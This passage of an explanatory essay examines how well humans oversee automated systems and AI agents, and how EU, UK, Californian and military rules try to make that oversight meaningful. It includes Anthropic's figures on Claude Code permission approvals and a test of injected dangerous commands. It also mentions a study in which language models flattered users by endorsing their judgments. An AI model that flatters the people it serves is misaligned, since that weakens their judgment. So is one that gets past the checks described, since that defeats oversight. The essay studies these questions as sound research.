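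Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and the feedback loop they describe is a hypothesis. Some of their evidence for lost skill comes from activities other than overseeing agents, such as writing essays with a chatbot. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, and reply that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Their remedies include letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before asking for a review, planting known errors to see whether the user notices, and rotating staff. They acknowledge that measuring how well people oversee agents is a form of workplace surveillance.

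Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its requests for permission to take an action. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips these requests altogether. Most requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless.

In an Anthropic experiment, an outside company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, at one point in each session, replaced a harmless request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

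The human testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, which now uses the checker by default instead of asking for permission. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. The results also omit how many safe commands the testers and the checker each blocked, which the break-even rule requires. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who must then judge the difficult cases with less recent practice than before.

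Users pay more attention to some decisions than to others. They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 percent of its permission requests. A user may reject a plan that contains no error because she wants something else. Even then, she gives the agent information that only she had, whereas she may know no more than the checker about whether a command is dangerous.

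Experience also changes how people supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with its models. Blockchain News reported that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. The figures do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

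### Why famous cases give no failure rates

These cases cannot show how often oversight fails, because nobody has counted the occasions on which it worked. Cigna's reviews became news because they were so fast, and investigators studied the 737 MAX because two had crashed. Nobody writes a report when a safety driver brakes in time or an insurance doctor opens a file and approves the claim. Petrov is famous partly because the stakes were so high, but American officers also recognised false missile warnings in 1979 and 1980, and there may have been others that no government has disclosed.

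Hindsight also makes the right decision look more obvious than it was. Investigators already know that the sensor was faulty or the missiles did not exist, so they can pick out the clues that pointed that way. A duty officer who had dismissed a real attack for Petrov's reasons would have seemed reckless.

Anthropic's experiment avoids both problems, because the researchers chose the dangerous commands in advance and counted every tester who saw one.

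## What laws require of the human, and whether the evidence supports it

Cigna's doctors signed medical denials in about a second each, despite state laws that require a doctor to review them. Newer laws on automated decisions require more than a signature, but they differ in what the overseer has to do, what she is entitled to know, and how a court or regulator could tell whether her employer has complied.

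### Article 22 and the credit score

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a loan refusal does. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Fieldfisher's *Article 22 GDPR* reproduces these safeguards from the older British version of the article.

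European data protection authorities stated in 2018 guidelines that a token human gesture does not exempt a decision from Article 22, because the article would protect hardly anyone if a bank could escape it by having an employee click "confirm". The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. But Article 22 gives the employee no right to information about the system. Other articles entitle the loan applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved", so she may have a stronger legal claim to an explanation than the employee who is supposed to check the result.

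In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. In the case before it, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. Had the Court agreed, only the bank would have owed the applicant an explanation, and it could not explain a score it had not calculated.

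The Court did not define "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time, but a high rate of agreement can also mean the scores are usually right. A regulator could learn more by giving loan officers the same files with altered scores, much as the software fault in Allegheny County did by accident. If the decisions followed the altered scores, the officers would be adding little.

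### Article 14, clause by clause

The EU's 2024 AI Act is more specific about the overseer. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, including software that helps decide who gets a job, a school place or an essential service. It mainly sets requirements for the companies that make these systems.

Its first paragraph requires makers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the second, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The maker can build these measures into the product or specify them for the employer to carry out. The fourth lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

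| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Evidence from earlier experiments and cases |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | A hiring manager who gets a warning about poor sound knows which scores to doubt |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Students who learned about automation bias obeyed fewer wrong instructions, but missed as many unannounced events |
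| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from a biased model |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Polish clerks had the power to change results and used it in fewer than one case in 100 |
| 4(e) | Interrupt the system so that it stops safely | The Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the motor but could not then move the tail surface by hand |

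Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, credits the article with addressing what oversight consists of, when many rules cover only whether a person is present. The article improves on those rules because its clauses cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. Clause 4(b), which requires makers to enable overseers to be aware of over-reliance, has the weakest support. A maker might try to comply with an on-screen notice, but in the flight simulator, the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no significant difference.

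The fifth paragraph covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Unlike the second person in Berger and colleagues' simulation, both people know which match the system proposed, so they may make the same mistake.

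Two other articles determine what the overseer is likely to know. Article 13 requires the maker's instructions to state the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it creates risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. Article 26 requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If the maker of Herbert's hiring software knew that the software ranked Black women too low, the maker would have to tell his company. Herbert would find out only if the company told him, and neither article would help him with a bias nobody had discovered.

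These requirements do not apply yet. Makers and employers were to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed the deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by safety law. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that some systems already on the market get a grace period. Companies already have a more general duty to take measures to support "AI literacy" among staff who operate AI systems, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

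According to the same article, a company that follows the EU's technical standards, once they are published, will be presumed to comply. Much will therefore depend on whether the standards require tests with real overseers. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a maker could provide clear instructions, a warning and a stop button and still sell software whose overseers miss nine errors in ten.

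### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten Article 22. According to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The statute, *Rights of the data subject*, now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

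Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards, but stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

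A person who receives a fully automated refusal therefore has rights that she may lose if someone was meaningfully involved. Suppose April applies to two British companies. The first lets software reject her and must allow her to contest the decision. At the second, Herbert reads her file and has the authority to overrule the software, but follows its unexplained advice to reject her. If a court called his involvement meaningful, April would lose these safeguards, even though he could not tell her why she ranked so low. This gives companies an incentive to appoint someone like Herbert.

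In a House of Lords debate in January 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tried to extend the provisions to "predominantly" automated decisions. He objected that the bill did not define meaningful involvement. The minister, Baroness Jones, had argued that the government could define it later by regulation, and the final statute gives ministers that power.

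For now, the details come from the ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), published for consultation on 31 March 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, employers must show that a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. A manager who reviews rejections a week after the emails have gone out would not meet this requirement. The ICO contacted more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*.

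Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights set a higher standard in September 2026. Crick quotes its view that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available.

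Applying the committee's standard strictly would change how people work. A reviewer who sees the software's answer first cannot easily tell how much it has shaped her own. Employers could ask her to record her opinion before she sees the software's answer, but that suits only reviewers who are about as good as the software. The committee's test does not account for this.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights also objected that companies that develop AI can pass liability to less powerful organisations that use it and are worse placed to prevent harm. The committee asked for a dedicated AI law that would require approval for high-risk systems before use and give everyone in the supply chain duties to check them, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). The government's deadline to reply has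 passed without commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

### California's rule for dismissals

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) summarises its terms. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely "primarily" on such a system, a human reviewer must first corroborate its output with other information. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, written before its final passage, calls this an "independent investigation" and lists managers' evaluations, personnel files, the worker's output, peer reviews and witness interviews as possible evidence. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the system's output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete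 or misleading, the employer may not use it.

Under most oversight rules, the system's output stands if the overseer does nothing, but in California a reviewer who finds no support for a dismissal must block it. This is a sensible response to automation bias, because the employer can no longer treat silence as agreement. It makes wrongful dismissals rarer but also keeps some workers whom the software correctly flagged, which is reasonable if unfair dismissal is the greater harm.

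A requirement for corroboration is weak if reviewers can count evidence that comes from the software's own data. Suppose software flags a warehouse worker because her scanner was idle for three hours. Her supervisor also called her unproductive in an evaluation, but based that on the same scanner data. A reviewer who accepts the evaluation as support has counted the evidence twice. A reviewer who interviews a colleague instead may learn that the scanner was broken. Enforcers could ask whether the supporting evidence would still exist if the software's data were wrong. The task also encourages reviewers to look for confirmation, and the pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire show how easily people find it.

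The worker gets information only after the decision. The employer must then tell her in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the output, and she can ask for a description of the data used. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill requiring advance notice. Penalties go up to $500 per violation, and workers cannot sue under the act themselves. A large employer may find it cheaper to pay these penalties than to investigate carefully.

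### Judgment and control over weapons

The AI Act exempts military systems. In the United States, a 2012 Defense Department directive, revised in 2023, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". American diplomats explained at the UN in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because no fixed level suits every weapon and situation. Wood's anti-tank weapon, which nobody can recall after launch, might satisfy the directive, because a commander can exercise judgment when she decides where and when to launch it.

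The directive requires more than that phrase suggests. The military must test autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, train operators to understand their limits, and design controls that trained operators readily understand. Senior officials must also review certain weapons before development and again before use. Operators are therefore supposed to learn roughly what Herbert never did. The evidence for compliance is a test and a signed review rather than a person's presence at the moment of attack.

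In the UN talks, a working draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" (quoted in BABL AI's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*). Requiring "control" goes further than the American standard, because a person can exercise judgment before an attack without being able to limit it afterwards. "Context-appropriate" leaves about as much room for disagreement as "appropriate" does in the American standard. The draft combines prohibitions with regulations, a structure Human Rights Watch welcomed on 1 September in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The wording remains a draft because the November conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

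Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, acknowledge that vague wording helps keep states talking. They propose making it specific by giving the human three jobs: act as a fail-safe when the weapon goes wrong, be accountable for the attack, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decision to use force against people. Because nobody can fully predict how autonomous weapons behave, they would require a high level of human control by default and allow exceptions only for specific weapons and uses that states agree on. States might accept an exception for Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming projectiles. They would find it harder to agree on the Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars, because civilians could enter the area in that time.

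BABL AI doubts that either kind of wording works for AI agents that gather and combine intelligence. An officer may approve a strike after reading a summary, but the agents have already chosen which reports to include. She would control the attack but have no way to know what the agents had left out.

### Green's argument

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials remain free to override an algorithm, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". His argument against relying on them has roughly these steps:

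1. Policies of this kind allow governments to use algorithms on condition that people oversee them.
2. The condition protects the public only if overseers can notice and correct an algorithm's errors and biases.
3. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
4. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe, so that governments adopt tools they ought to repair or reject.
5. When such a tool causes harm, the official who was supposed to catch the error takes the blame, and the agency and vendor escape it.

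Green illustrates the fourth step with the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced in 2013 after seeing his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Loomis objected that he could not challenge a score whose formula the company kept secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to keep using such scores, partly because they were free to disregard them. It also required a written warning about the tool's limits, including studies that had raised questions about racial bias. Nobody had shown that judges who read the warning could correct for any such bias. Judges' power to override the scores thus helped justify a tool that the court had reasons to doubt.

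Research on automation bias strongly supports the third step, but that step concerns what people do on average, and Allegheny's staff did notice many faulty scores. The fourth step is harder to establish, because one judgment does not show how often governments would have rejected an algorithm if they could not promise human review. Some might have bought the same software and used it without a reviewer. Still, Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that American policymakers now choose human review almost by default and find it politically reassuring, as Green's account would predict. The Tempe crash partly fits the fifth step, since only the safety driver faced criminal charges.

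### Justifying and testing a system first

Green wants to move the main burden from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. If its plan included human oversight, it would have to show evidence that people can do what the plan expects of them. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

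A county needs to know how its judges decide when they see the score, so it would have to test the judges and the algorithm together. Such a test can require many cases. Suppose staff override 60 of 1,000 recommendations and are right in 35 of those cases and wrong in 25. Chance could easily produce that net gain of 10 correct decisions. The agency would need about 4,700 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain at this rate by the usual statistical standard. An office that handles 500 a year would need more than nine years, and the vendor would probably have changed the software by then.

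Smaller agencies could pool their results or use simulated cases with known answers, although people may behave differently when nobody's liberty is at stake. Bail and hiring decisions also leave some outcomes unobserved. These difficulties are a reason not to demand proof for every minor tool, but they don't justify the present rules, which let an agency rely on an overseer whom nobody has tested.

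### Contesting decisions and other reasons for a human

Green's evidence mostly concerns people who review a steady stream of outputs. A right to contest works differently, because the affected person chooses the cases and may bring private information, such as that the debt on her file belongs to someone with the same name. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. If people contest 20 of the wrong decisions and 38 of the 950 right ones, about a third of contested decisions are wrong, compared with a twentieth of all decisions. Under the break-even rule, a reviewer of every case must be at least 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. A reviewer who sees only contested cases must be at least 1.9 times as likely.

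The mathematics therefore supports human intervention on request, which European and British law provide, more than it supports having a person glance at every decision. But the other 30 wrong decisions stand, and the Joint Committee found that people are often unaware that AI has affected them. The reviewer also needs some independence, since someone outside Cigna had to overturn the mistaken vitamin D denial.

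Davidovic distinguished several purposes of control, and accuracy is only one of them. Crick cites work by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, who include slowing a process down in their own list. If the purpose is dignity, Green's evidence about errors is not an argument against keeping a person involved. But dignity does not excuse nominal oversight either, because a defendant whose judge signs without reading has hardly received a human decision.

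Green's critics can also point to the minority of bail judges who did better than the algorithm. Removing every judge's discretion would lose what these judges know, but requiring a human decision in every case also gives discretion to the judges who did no better. This finding supports testing overseers, which is close to Green's own proposal. It counts against his third step only if that step is read as a claim about everyone.

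### The people around the system

Green would hold institutions responsible, while Article 14 concentrates on the design of the system. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that both the research and the AI Act pay too much attention to the link between one machine and one designated human. In her view, professionals develop expertise through contact with other people, rather than simply carrying it around and applying it. The quality of oversight therefore depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, and on their relationships with its developers and with the people their decisions affect.

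Banks worries that AI will weaken the first of these. A doctor who gets a confident answer from software may stop asking a colleague and may grow less used to criticism. Banks cites a study in which leading language models endorsed their users' judgments 49 percent more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them. The study did not test professional overseers, so Banks is inferring that flattery would make oversight worse.

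Some of the earlier evidence fits her account, such as the team discussions in Colorado and the incomplete report that one Lion Air crew left for the next. But having a co-pilot made no difference in the flight simulator. Contact with colleagues probably helps most when they know different things.

Banks also wants professionals to help developers collect data, monitor models and repair them. The AI Act provides for this in a limited way, by requiring employers to monitor high-risk systems and, where relevant, report what they find to the makers. But this reporting is between companies. Article 14 gives a hiring manager who notices that the software marks down people with a certain accent no right to question its developers or to hear whether anyone has fixed the fault.
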